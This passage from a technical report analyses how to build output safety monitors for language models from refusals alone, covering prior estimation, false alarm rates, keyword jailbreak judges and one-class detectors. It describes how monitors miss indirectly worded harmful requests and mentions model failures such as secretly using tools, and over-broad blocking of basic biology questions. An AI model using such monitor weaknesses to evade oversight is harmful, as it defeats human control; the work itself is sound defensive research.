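AlphaMax, by Jain, White and colleagues, also tries a range of candidate priors. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, it computes a likelihood for each candidate and picks the point where the likelihood starts to drop sharply, but it isn't guaranteed to converge to the true prior. Jain and colleagues later extended this line of work to labelled samples that contain mistakes, such as harmful answers that software has labelled as refusals. Their extension requires irreducibility in both directions, meaning that neither class is a mixture containing the other. It corrects for harmful examples in the labelled sample, but not for harmless answers missing from it.

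### Corrections that make the estimate smaller

More recent methods try to handle cases where irreducibility fails. The regrouping method of Yao and colleagues finds a small region where harmful answers are rarest relative to safe ones, and counts any harmful answers in that region as part of the labelled class. The region is then an anchor set for the regrouped classes, so an ordinary estimator works on them. The estimate is too high because the labelled class now includes some harmful answers, but only slightly if the region contains few of them. In one of their examples, the true prior is 0.5, existing estimators give 0.7, and regrouping gives 0.51.

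Zhu and colleagues use knowledge about how likely some outputs are to be safe. In the last row of the earlier table, safe recipes make up 54% of the traffic and harmful ones 3%, so a recipe has a 94.7% chance of being safe. If an expert can supply that figure, the method randomly discards 5.3% of the recipes, which leaves 97% of the traffic. An ordinary estimator then gives about 0.928 for the remaining traffic, and multiplying by 0.97 gives the correct prior of 0.9. An upper bound on the chance that an output is safe also works if it is exact somewhere. A looser bound may leave some bias but never makes the estimate worse in the limit of infinite data.

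*Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) also discusses estimators that are biased upwards, and describes a correction by du Plessis and colleagues that penalises impossible mixtures.

None of these corrections would help a team with only refusals. They are meant for cases where standard estimators overestimate the labelled class's share of the traffic, but using only refusals makes the estimated safe share far too low. The discarding method can't raise the limiting estimate above κ, so it would give at most 3%. Regrouping would choose its region from among the refusals and also leave the estimate at 3%.

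*Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) estimates the labelling rate by collecting new labels, and a team can calculate the prior from that rate. Its algorithm keeps a set of candidate boundaries that fit the labels so far. It requests labels for examples that every candidate classifies as positive, and its estimate is the share of requests that return a label. This would help if a request could return a label for any safe output. If only refusals could get a label, the candidates might agree only on refusals, and the estimated labelling rate would then be 1.

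### How fast the estimates improve

Blanchard and colleagues constructed an estimator that converges to the true prior under irreducibility alone, but its convergence can be arbitrarily slow. As the example with paragraph lengths shows, the most informative outputs may be so rare that only an enormous sample contains enough of them.

Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, proved that a stronger assumption gives a definite rate. That assumption is the anchor-set condition. If n is the size of the smaller sample, the error shrinks in proportion to

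√(log n / n),

as Yao and colleagues write it, so halving the error takes slightly more than four times as much data. The kernel method and best-bin estimation achieve about the same rate under their own conditions. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, prove upper and lower bounds on the number of labelled and unlabelled examples needed to learn the classifier itself, without assuming that the learner knows the prior.

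A good rate can still hide a large constant. One guarantee for the kernel method applies only when both samples are larger than

(12/(1 − π))² × log(1/δ) / α²,

where α measures how well the kernel separates the classes and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − 4δ. With π at 0.999, α at 1 and a probability of 95%, this is about 630 million examples of each kind. The method probably works with far fewer, since guarantees like this cover the worst case. But its published algorithm also stops searching at a prior of 0.9. On the invented traffic it would report that at least 10% of outputs were harmful, unless someone raised the limit.

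Published tests mostly use much more balanced data. Garg and colleagues compared estimators on image and text datasets where the true prior was 0.5. Their best method, which alternates between best-bin estimation and retraining the classifier, had an average error of 0.008 on film reviews. On images, the error ranged from 0.003 to 0.225, depending on the dataset and the network. An error of 0.008 is small when the classes are equal in size, but it is eight times the harmful share of the invented traffic. The errors might be smaller with a prior close to 1, but these results don't show that.

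### Measuring harm at one in a thousand

Suppose that a team has what a refusal-only team lacks, a random sample of n safe outputs, along with n unlabelled outputs. It also knows a region that contains a fraction p of safe outputs and no harmful ones. To estimate the prior, it divides the share of unlabelled outputs in the region by the share of labelled outputs there. When π is close to 1, both shares are close to p, and the standard error of the ratio is approximately

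√(2(1 − p) / (np)).

The harmful share in the invented traffic is 0.001. Even a standard error of 0.0005 would leave a 95% confidence interval running from about zero to 0.002. The number of examples needed to get that far depends heavily on the region:

| Share of safe outputs in the harm-free region | Examples of each kind for a standard error of 0.0005 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 million |
| 99% | about 81,000 |

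A busy service could collect 81,000 examples, but a team that still has to build its monitor is unlikely to know of a region that holds 99% of safe outputs and no harmful ones. Such a region would already be an excellent monitor, because flagging everything outside it would catch all the harm with a false alarm rate of 1%. Reducing the standard error to 0.0001, a tenth of the harmful share, would take 25 times as much data in either case.

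By comparison, people could estimate the harmful share with the same standard error of 0.0005 by reading a random sample of about 4,000 outputs, if they judged each one correctly. They would find about four harmful outputs.

Smaller regions make the estimate much noisier. With 3,000 examples of each kind and a region that holds 1% of safe outputs, the standard error is about 0.26. The lowest ratio over many such regions will probably be well below 1 by chance, so an estimator that uses it will probably overestimate harm by a large amount.

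The labelled sample also has to match current traffic very closely. Suppose recipes made up 10% of safe outputs when the team collected its sample but now make up 9.9%, a change that a public holiday could cause. Recipes' share of the traffic divided by their share of the sample is then 0.999 × 0.099/0.10, or about 0.989. An estimator that picks out recipes would put the harmful share at 1.1% or more, at least eleven times the true share of 0.1%.

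Even with perfectly matched samples, a team can't use these data to prove that harm is rare. Blanchard and colleagues show how to calculate a lower confidence limit for the harmful share that holds for any pair of distributions. With it, the team might establish, for example, that at least 0.05% of outputs are harmful. They also prove that no useful upper limit holds for every pair of distributions, even among pairs that satisfy irreducibility, because harmful outputs can be arbitrarily hard to tell from safe ones. To claim that at most 0.2% of outputs are harmful, the team would need a further assumption about what harmful outputs look like, or labels for some of the traffic.

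## How often harmless answers are flagged

A monitor that flagged everything except refusals would raise 97,000 flags in the invented traffic, with a false alarm rate of 97% and a precision of about 0.1%. A reviewer spending a minute on each flag would need about 1,600 hours.

Much lower false alarm rates are still too high. The table assumes that the monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful answers.

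| False alarm rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 96,900 | 0.09% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

For at least half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate can't exceed the detection rate multiplied by the ratio of harmful to safe outputs. Here the limit is 0.9 × 100/99,900, or about 0.09%. Passing every refusal barely helps meet this limit, so the monitor also has to pass about 999 of every 1,000 harmless answers.

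A team can estimate its false alarm rate without labels if it knows that harmful outputs are rare. If at most 0.1% of outputs are harmful and the monitor flags 5%, then at least 4.9% of all outputs are safe but flagged. The team could also use this reasoning to set its threshold, raising it until the monitor flags only 100 of the 100,000 outputs. That would limit false alarms to 100, but a detector fitted to refusals would flag the 100 outputs least like a refusal, whether or not they were harmful.

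### Judges that look for refusal phrases

A keyword judge searches a reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and labels any reply without one as harmful. Researchers adopted this rule to measure the success of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. A keyword judge isn't trained, but it classifies replies much as a monitor trained only on refusals would.

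*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges on 200 replies to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless examples from XSTest. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked two judges on 100 replies to harmful requests. Both papers used the majority view of three experts as the correct label. The counts and precision in the table are calculated from the rates they published.

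| | Chao and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies | 190 | 62 |
| Harmful replies | 110 | 38 |
| Keyword judge: agreement with experts | 56.0% | 62.0% |
| Keyword judge: false alarm rate | 64.2% | 53.2% |
| Keyword judge: harmful replies missed | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| Keyword judge: precision | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-4 as judge: false alarm rate | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4 as judge: harmful replies missed | 9.1% | 13.2% |

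In both studies, GPT-4 missed exactly as many harmful replies as the keyword judge but raised far fewer false alarms, because it assessed the content of each reply. Park and colleagues still went back to the keyword judge for two more sets of harmful requests.

The 33 false alarms in their sample were replies to harmful requests that contained no stock refusal phrase but were harmless. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls refusal matching a weak proxy because a reply can avoid an explicit refusal and still give the attacker nothing useful. One of Mu's two test sets contains 330 replies to jailbreak prompts, with explicit refusals left out, and human annotators counted only 73 of them as successful attacks. A monitor that flagged every non-refusal would be wrong about the other 257, although some of those may contain part of what the attacker wanted.

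The best of the six newer judges that Mu compared breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and checks whether the reply answers them. Its verdicts matched people's on 92% of one test set and 95% of the other, with false alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. A rate of 3.9% would still produce about 3,900 false alarms in the invented traffic, though ordinary harmless answers should be easier to judge than failed jailbreaks.

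These rates don't carry over to ordinary traffic. Two thirds of the first sample and all of the second came from harmful requests, which models often refuse, and a keyword judge counts refusals as safe. In the second sample, 29 of the 62 safe replies contained a refusal phrase, so the judge wrongly flagged the other 53%. If only 3% of safe replies are refusals, as in the invented traffic, the false alarm rate rises towards 97%. Precision also falls, from about 50% to about 0.1%, mainly because harmful replies are much rarer in that traffic than in the samples, where they made up more than a third.

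Some harmless answers would avoid being flagged only because they happen to contain a listed phrase. The list that Park and colleagues published includes "As an", so a recipe with the sentence "As an alternative, use red lentils" would pass, and so would a harmful answer that used the same words.

### A detector trained on 40,000 safe prompts

A monitor trained only on refusals does badly because its training data includes so little safe text. The three detectors discussed below learned from much broader safe data, and their results suggest how well a one-class monitor could perform with such data.

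Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, make the most ambitious case for learning only from safe text. Their system, T3, learned from about 40,000 safe prompts in public collections of instructions. Three embedding models turn each prompt into a vector. T3 then draws a neighbourhood around each prompt, just large enough to hold a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, and takes four measurements for each embedding model:

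- whether the new prompt falls inside the neighbourhood of any safe reference prompt
- how many of the reference neighbourhoods contain it
- what share of the reference prompts fall inside the new prompt's own neighbourhood
- whether any reference prompt falls inside it at all.

This gives twelve numbers per prompt. T3 fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to the numbers for safe prompts and flags new prompts whose numbers look unusual.

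On six collections of toxic and hateful text, the support vector version had an AUROC between 0.963 and 0.994. Ganguly and colleagues also report FPR@95, which they define as the false alarm rate when the threshold catches 95% of harmful prompts. It was 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, compared with 52% for the best competing system and above 70% for most. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, T3's best figure was 15.8%, compared with 66.5% for the best competing system.

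The published numbers don't fit this definition. If it were right, a monitor with a 2.0% false alarm rate would raise about 2,000 false alarms in the invented traffic.

The mismatch is clearest in the test of over-refusal, the tendency to reject safe requests. The test used 1,500 safe prompts that often cause models to refuse, and 600 toxic ones. T3's best FPR@95 was 0.2217, which matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts. It can't be a share of the 1,500 safe prompts, because that would be 332.55 prompts. Nearly every other figure in the same column also matches a whole number of prompts out of 600.

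The F1 scores in that test, which combine precision and recall, fit the same explanation. Several of the weakest methods scored 0.8333, which is exactly what a method would score by labeling every prompt safe if "safe" were the positive class.

FPR@95 is almost certainly the share of harmful prompts that T3 passes when its threshold is set to pass 95% of safe prompts. This convention is common in out-of-distribution detection, which treats the familiar class as positive. The word "positive" causes the same confusion here as it does in PU learning. On this reading, every test fixed the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 2.0% is the share of offensive posts that T3 missed. That is still a good result, but the 5% rate means about 5,000 false alarms in the invented traffic, and tests that fix this rate can't show whether T3 reduces over-refusal.

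### Where the safe test prompts came from

A bigger problem is that the safe test prompts resembled the training data. Ganguly and colleagues held them out from the same mixture they used to train T3. For the over-refusal test, they trained a new version on 3,500 prompts from the same pool as the 1,500 test prompts, so even the safe prompts that look harmful were similar to ones in its training data.

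The harmful prompts came from different sources than the safe ones, and often differed from them in ways unrelated to harm. OffensEval and two of the other hate speech collections contain social media posts, while the safe prompts are instructions and questions for an assistant. T3 could do well on this test by learning to tell posts from instructions. A harmless post about football might look just as unusual to T3 as a hateful one, but the test included no harmless posts.

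T3 did much worse on some sets where harmful prompts read more like ordinary requests. Its AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.73 on BeaverTails and from 0.58 to 0.68 on XSTest, depending on the version.

Ganguly and colleagues offer one test as evidence that T3 can detect disguised harmful requests. The test used 46 harmful requests rewritten as innocent study questions, along the lines of "I am studying chemistry, explain this reaction". T3 separated these from ordinary safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. This score is high, but the test included no harmless questions in the same style, so T3 may have responded to the phrasing rather than the intent.

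Most of these tests used prompts, but an output monitor has to judge replies. The closest test to this used pairs of replies from the HH-RLHF dataset, in which people preferred one reply to the other. With the preferred replies as the safe class, neither T3 nor any other method did significantly better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because the preferred replies contained a lot of toxic text and the two replies sometimes differed by a single word. The rejected reply isn't always harmful either, so this test probably makes T3 look worse than it is.

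They also built T3 into software that runs language models, to check each answer every 20 tokens as the model wrote it. This slowed generation by only 1.5% to 6%. In that experiment, they didn't measure how many harmless answers T3 would interrupt.

T3 may also lose accuracy when harm is rare. Its last two measurements depend on the new prompt's neighbourhood among the other prompts in the test batch, and the theory behind them assumes that a batch is either all safe or all harmful. What matters is the density of safe reference prompts divided by the density of the batch. Take a kind of text that is 100 times as common among harmful prompts as among safe ones. In a batch of harmful prompts the ratio is 0.01, which looks very unusual. In traffic where 0.1% of prompts are harmful, it is

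1 / (0.999 + 0.001 × 100) = 0.91,

which is close to the value of 1 for safe prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two measurements that depend on the batch, T3's AUROC on four test sets fell from about 0.997 or higher to between 0.949 and 0.967. The reported FPR@95 rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. Performance on live traffic could be closer to these weaker results.

### Harmless answers of an unfamiliar kind

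In *Local Sparsity*, Chen and colleagues ran the missing test on replies, checking how their detector handled harmless text unlike its training data.

The researchers collected about 206,000 safe outputs for each of six open models. The model's correct refusals of jailbreak attempts were only one part of this collection, which also included maths solutions, computer programs, replies to general instructions, answers to exam questions and the safe parts of two safety datasets. They used 80% of the outputs to fit the detectors and held out the rest.

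The detector reads the model's internal activations at the end of its reply. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, converts these into 16,384 features, only a small number of which are active at a time. The simpler of the study's two main methods groups the safe outputs into 50 to 200 clusters and keeps only the features most often active in safe outputs. It then scores a new output by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster. The other method learns a separate set of features for each cluster and scores an output by how badly those features reconstruct its activations.

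The next table gives the results for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. Here all the safe test outputs were of familiar kinds. The supervised probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled harmful and safe outputs.

| Method | AUROC | Detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters with shared features | 0.86–0.94 | 26–68% |
| Clusters with learned features | 0.90–0.92 | 45–72% |
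| One-class support vector machine | 0.83–0.89 | 19–69% |
| Supervised probe | 0.97–0.99 | 91–96% |

These are respectable results for detectors that never saw a harmful output. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between their methods and the probe to not assuming that the team knows in advance what harm looks like. In the invented traffic, though, the second method would produce 4,995 false alarms and between 45 and 72 correct flags at the 5% threshold. Its precision would be about 1%, and even the supervised probe's would be only about 2%.

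The researchers then added two kinds of harmless data that the detector had not seen: commonsense sentence-completion questions and ordinary helpful conversations. They kept the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe outputs. The simpler method flagged 12% of the new harmless outputs from one model, 16% from another, and 62%, 73%, 83% and 92% from the other four.

Raising the threshold would not fix the worst of these detectors. When the new outputs were counted among the safe ones, AUROC dropped to between 0.27 and 0.75, and it was below 0.5 for three of the six models. For those three, a random harmful output usually looked more normal than a random safe one. The same reversal happened in the one-dimensional example when harmful answers were closer to refusals than harmless answers were.

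### Correcting the scores with a few labels

Chen and colleagues found a way to fix most of this problem with a modest number of labels. The method relies on how outputs cluster. Between 2 and 9 clusters held half of the harmful outputs, and between 1 and 3 held half of the unfamiliar harmless ones. These two groups of clusters did not overlap on any model.

The correction therefore adjusts the score separately in each cluster. If s(x) is the original score of output x and c is its cluster, the new score is

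g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c,

and the estimated probability of harm is 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))). Logistic regression chooses the two numbers a_c and b_c from labelled outputs in that cluster. A low b_c makes the detector less suspicious of everything in a cluster full of harmless conversations. A negative a_c reverses the ranking in a cluster where harmful outputs lie closer to the centre than safe ones. Clusters with few labels stay close to a single pair of numbers fitted to all the labelled data. That single pair would achieve nothing alone, because applying the same positive multiplier and offset everywhere doesn't change the order of the scores.

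The labels covered 1% of the harmful outputs (about 3,100), 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones (about 540), and half of the held-out familiar safe outputs. The next table compares results across all six models at a threshold that still flags 5% of familiar safe outputs.

| Method | AUROC | False alarm rate on the two new kinds of output |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features, uncorrected | 0.27–0.75 | 12–92% |
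| Shared features, corrected | 0.96–0.99 | 0.2–4.1% |
| Learned features, corrected | 0.98–0.99 | 0–0.7% |
| Supervised probe | 0.95–0.98 | 1.7–7.0% |

Even about ten labelled examples of each kind helped. They raised the simpler method's AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.89.

The corrected detector no longer learns from safe examples alone, since it needs labelled harmful outputs. It also needs labelled harmless outputs from the two kinds of text that had caused the false alarms, and the test outputs came from those same two sources. The experiment doesn't show how the detector would treat a third unfamiliar kind, such as poetry or legal advice. Without labelled examples of that kind, it could easily flag much of it.

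Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and don't recommend such detectors as replacements for supervised systems. They warn that an operator annoyed by false alarms might loosen the threshold and let more harmful outputs through.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The MOOD benchmark shows how badly a detector can react to one unfamiliar feature. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors catch kinds of misbehaviour that their developers never anticipated. They trained a safety classifier on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and deliberately left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, insecure code and lying about using software tools.

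They then combined the classifier with detectors of unusual text. One used the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's activations and those of the safe training conversations. Another used perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. The combined score was the classifier's score plus a multiple of the detector's score. Every threshold flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

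The team machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili to test for false alarms. The table shows the results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model.

| Monitor | Average detection rate on the seven new failures | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
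| With Mahalanobis distance and 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Adding the Mahalanobis distance helped the monitor catch 6 percentage points more of the new failures, but also made it flag almost every conversation in Swahili. If 1% of the harmless answers in the invented traffic (969 answers) were in Swahili, the monitor would flag about 950 of them. If the traffic also included 100 harmful answers like those in the benchmark, the monitor would catch about six more of them than it did without the distance.

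The same monitor caught only 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code and 8.5% of those in which the model secretly used its tools. It measures how unusual a conversation is, not how harmful, and it evidently scored a harmless chat in Swahili as far more unusual than a harmful program in English.

Feng and colleagues emphasize the last row. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's safe data cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without reducing detection. They conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms after checking that the conversations are harmless. This seems right when a language causes the false alarms, because somebody will soon notice the pattern. It is less reassuring for the many smaller ways harmless answers vary, since developers would add examples of each only after it had caused false alarms. The 7.6% rate is also still far above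 the 1% rate on familiar conversations.

### Why the results differ, and what they imply for refusals

T3 appears to flag very few harmless answers, while the other two studies report false alarm rates above 90%. The results differ mostly because the researchers counted different kinds of test data as safe.

| Study | Safe training data | False alarm rate on familiar safe text | False alarm rate on unfamiliar harmless text |
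|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguly and colleagues | 40,000 prompts | probably 5% | not measured in the main tests |
| Chen and colleagues, uncorrected | about 165,000 outputs | 5% | 12–92% |
| Feng and colleagues, with Mahalanobis distance | the safe share of 85,000 conversations | 1% | 98% |

The team sets the false alarm rate on familiar text when it chooses the threshold, but nothing in the training data controls the rate on unfamiliar text. Differences between the methods and the models also affect the rate, as the range from 12% to 92% shows, but the choice of test data explains why T3's results contain no comparable failure.

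Ganguly and colleagues describe a case in which the safe data consisted only of mathematics problems and the other text was about philosophy, literature or cooking. Nearly every method separated the two, often almost perfectly. They count this as a success, because an operator might want a maths tutor to stay on the subject. For a general assistant, it would mean flagging harmless answers such as recipes. Refusals are narrower than mathematics problems, so a detector fitted to them would probably flag other harmless text too.

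The false alarm rate of any of these detectors is a weighted average. If u is the share of safe traffic that doesn't resemble the training data,

false alarm rate = (1 − u) × (rate on familiar text) + u × (rate on unfamiliar text).

A team with broad safe data might reduce u to a few per cent. With refusals alone, u is 97% in the invented traffic. If the monitor flags 12.3% of unfamiliar text, the lowest rate Chen and colleagues measured, and 5% of refusals, the formula gives a false alarm rate of about 12%, or 12,000 false alarms. Using their highest rate, 92%, gives about 89%. Both results are probably too low, because those detectors had learned from programs, explanations and conversations as well as refusals, which should have made new harmless text look less strange.

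By the same formula, even a detector that never flagged familiar text and flagged only 12.3% of the rest would need u to be below about 0.8% to reach an overall false alarm rate of 0.1%. The safe training data would therefore have to resemble more than 99% of the safe traffic, but refusals resemble about 3% of it.

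## What further information makes the task solvable

In the construction with 970 possible worlds, refusals and unlabelled outputs determined everything except which kind of answer the safety policy forbids. A team can settle this by restricting the monitor to requests whose only safe reply is a refusal, checking a broad sample of harmless answers, labelling some harmful answers, or writing the policy down and generating examples from it. Restricting the monitor needs the least new data about outputs and is the strongest case for training on refusals alone.

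### Requests with only one safe reply

Take a set of requests for which only a refusal is safe. Let p_D, r_D and h_D be the distributions of all replies, refusals and harmful answers to those requests, and let ρ be the share of replies that are refusals. Then

p_D(x) = ρ r_D(x) + (1 − ρ) h_D(x).

With no harmless answers left to classify, refusals make up the whole safe class. A random sample of them therefore satisfies the random labelling assumption, and the PU methods that failed on general traffic become valid. The team may not need those methods, because a program that recognises refusals and flags everything else would make no mistakes.

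The exact condition is that, within the restricted set, every reply that isn't a refusal is harmful. This is much stricter than requiring every request to be harmful, as a dual-use question shows. Anthropic mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Suppose a user asks how venom led to the drug and how to isolate the toxin, and the policy forbids giving the isolation procedure. A full answer would be harmful, but the model could leave out the procedure and still tell the history of the drug and explain in general terms what the venom does to blood pressure. That reply is safe and useful, yet the monitor would flag it. The question therefore fails the condition, even though it includes a request for something forbidden.

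Harmless replies like this are common even when the request is plainly malicious, as Mu's jailbreak replies showed. Models with safe-completion training should produce more of them.

An operator can make the condition true by forbidding every substantive answer in some domain. Anthropic came close to this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, although its classifier learned from a written policy and not from refusals. A journalist at Understanding AI, in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. If the policy forbids all biology, that switch isn't an error, but it still keeps a student from getting the stronger model's answer to a basic question. Anthropic defended the broad block as a temporary measure, saying the alternative was to hold the whole model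 back for weeks or months.

This also requires a recogniser for requests in the restricted set. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 requests in the invented traffic belong to the set, and the recogniser wrongly includes 1% of the other 99,000, or 990 ordinary requests. If 3% of the replies to those 990 are refusals, the monitor flags the other 960 replies, and these alone bring the overall false alarm rate to about 1%. The monitor also misses harmful answers to requests outside the set.

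The combined system is in effect a prompt filter that makes an exception for refusals. Nearly all its information about what is harmful is in the recogniser, which needs labelled requests or a list of forbidden subjects. Labelled requests are safer to keep than labelled answers, because a request for a dangerous procedure doesn't usually contain the procedure. This design may be reasonable for a narrow domain if the operator is willing to give up safe partial answers.

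### Clearing refusals before the main monitor

A more modest use for a refusal recogniser is as a first stage. It passes the refusals and sends everything else to a second monitor that can judge harm. In their work on re-using a model's internal representations, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost of two-stage screening as

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage,

where f is the fraction of traffic that goes on to the second stage. With 3,000 refusals in 100,000 outputs, f is 0.97, so the saving can't exceed 3% of the second stage's cost.

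The first stage uses up some of that saving. Cunningham and colleagues give illustrative compute figures for several classifiers, as percentages of the compute their largest model uses. That model also served as their second stage. A probe (a simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activations) uses about 0.1%, a small separate model 2%, and a medium one 9%. With those figures, the net saving would be 2.9% with the probe and 1% with the small model, but the medium model would make the system use 6% more compute.

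Even 3% is probably too high, because refusals are short. If refusals average 36 words, as the replies did in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and other answers average 300, then refusals make up only about 0.4% of the text the second monitor would have to read.

The recogniser could also lower the detection rate. If 10 of the 100 harmful answers open with an apology and the recogniser clears them, the second monitor never checks them, and the detection rate can't rise above 90%. A stricter filter that accepts only stock phrases would avoid most of this risk but save even less.

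Two-stage screening works far better when the first stage can clear harmless answers as well as refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe trained on both harmful and harmless conversations. The probe sends only about 5.5% of real traffic to the compute-intensive second stage. The 94.5% it clears is roughly thirty times the share that clearing refusals alone would remove in the invented traffic.

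### Checked harmless answers

A random sample of all safe outputs would restore the random labelling assumption. Under irreducibility, comparing that sample with the traffic would identify the harmful distribution. The sample has to include recipes, programs, legal explanations and every other kind of safe output, in roughly the proportions in which they occur in the traffic.

The simplest way to get such a sample is to draw outputs from the traffic at random and have readers discard the harmful ones. Without the discarding, the labelled sample has the same distribution as the traffic, so comparing the two cannot help identify harmful outputs. If readers catch every harmful output, a kind of output that is always harmful appears in the traffic but never in the labelled sample, so the ratio of its frequency in the traffic to its frequency in the sample is infinite. If they miss half the harmful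 outputs, that ratio falls to about 2, compared with about 1 for ordinary outputs.

Checking 10,000 outputs at a minute each takes about 167 hours, and careful readers would find around 10 harmful ones. Those 10 are labelled harmful examples, so a team that checks its traffic this way no longer has only safe examples to learn from. The team could avoid the reading by collecting text from sources it trusts, such as mathematics solutions, but that sample wouldn't match the traffic, and the detectors would flag harmless answers of unfamiliar kinds.

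### A small sample of harmful answers

Labelled harmful answers provide the missing information directly. If they are a random sample of the harmful answers in the traffic, the team doesn't need any refusals. The same algebra that justified comparing traffic with safe outputs also works the other way round:

p(x)/h(x) = π s(x)/h(x) + (1 − π).

Here s(x) is again the distribution of safe outputs. The two ratios increase together, so a classifier that learns to distinguish harmful outputs from unlabelled traffic ranks outputs in the same order as one trained on harmful and safe outputs. Some of the unlabelled outputs are harmful, but at one in a thousand they have little effect on training.

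A small sample of harmful answers can miss whole kinds of harm. If harmful answers come in 20 equally common kinds, a random sample of 30 would miss about four kinds, while a sample of 100 would probably miss none. Finding 30 by reading random traffic would mean checking about 30,000 outputs, or 500 hours of work at a minute each. Red-teamers, people paid to provoke harmful answers, can produce examples much faster, but their examples may not resemble what real attackers will get. Either way, the team has to handle and store dangerous text, and it learns little about harms that nobody has thought of yet.

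A small sample of harmful outputs is more useful when combined with broad safe data. Chen and colleagues corrected their detectors' scores using labels for about 1% of the harmful outputs, along with labelled harmless outputs.

### A written policy

A policy in plain language can define what is allowed in cases for which the team has no examples. A model can then use the policy to write examples of both allowed and forbidden content, including pairs that differ only in the forbidden detail. Anthropic calls its policies constitutions, and gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing Schedule 1 chemicals. A monitor couldn't learn that distinction from refusals alone, because they don't include the homework answers.

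The revision of Fable 5's biology safeguards shows how much the policy affects what a classifier blocks. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier allows many answers about lab results and symptoms that the old one blocked.

Policies are hard to get right. Even after the revision, Fable 5 routed virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to another model because Anthropic couldn't yet separate legitimate research from misuse. The team must also generate harmful text, or at least harmful requests, and these examples may differ from real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues list more representative training data as a possible improvement.

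| Added information | What it settles | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction to requests with no safe reply except refusal | Every non-refusal in the set is harmful | A recogniser for those requests | The monitor flags safe partial answers and ignores harm outside the set |
| Checked harmless answers covering ordinary use | What safe output looks like, so that traffic reveals the rest | Reading about 1,000 outputs for each harmful one removed | Rare kinds of harmless answer are missing |
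| A small labelled sample of harmful answers | Where some of the harm lies | Finding, handling and storing dangerous text | New kinds of harm are missing |
| A written policy with generated examples of both classes | Which answers are forbidden, including cases nobody has seen | Expert drafting, and generating harmful text | Generated examples differ from real traffic, and the policy may be vague |

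### Which labels are worth most

Most teams can label only a limited number of examples. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides evidence about which examples to label. A monitor adds nothing when it flags a request that the model would have refused anyway.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and had language models write versions that kept the intent but varied how openly they stated it. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model, replied eight times to each version, and a request counted as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests in their most explicit form and 340 in their least explicit. Seven monitors then judged the requests, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless ones. The table shows the detection rates for the least explicit versions.

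| Monitor | On the 307 requests the model refused | On the 340 requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor was worse on the requests that the model answered. Combining monitors hardly helped, since they tended to miss the same requests. When two monitors shared the 1% allowance and either could raise a flag, no pair did better than the best single monitor.

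Karne suggests that the model and the monitors both treat openly stated harm as the sign of harm. To test this, Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activations along the direction that separates blunt versions of requests from indirect ones, without changing the text. The share of answered requests that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A direction computed from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%, so the monitor was evidently responding to bluntness as well as to danger. Karne tested this on only one monitor.

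Karne next retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the rest, resetting the threshold to 1% each time. The training sets differed in which versions and which harmless requests they included.

| Training data | Detection on answered requests | False alarms on indirectly worded harmless requests | False alarms on harmless requests with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
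| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three versions | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
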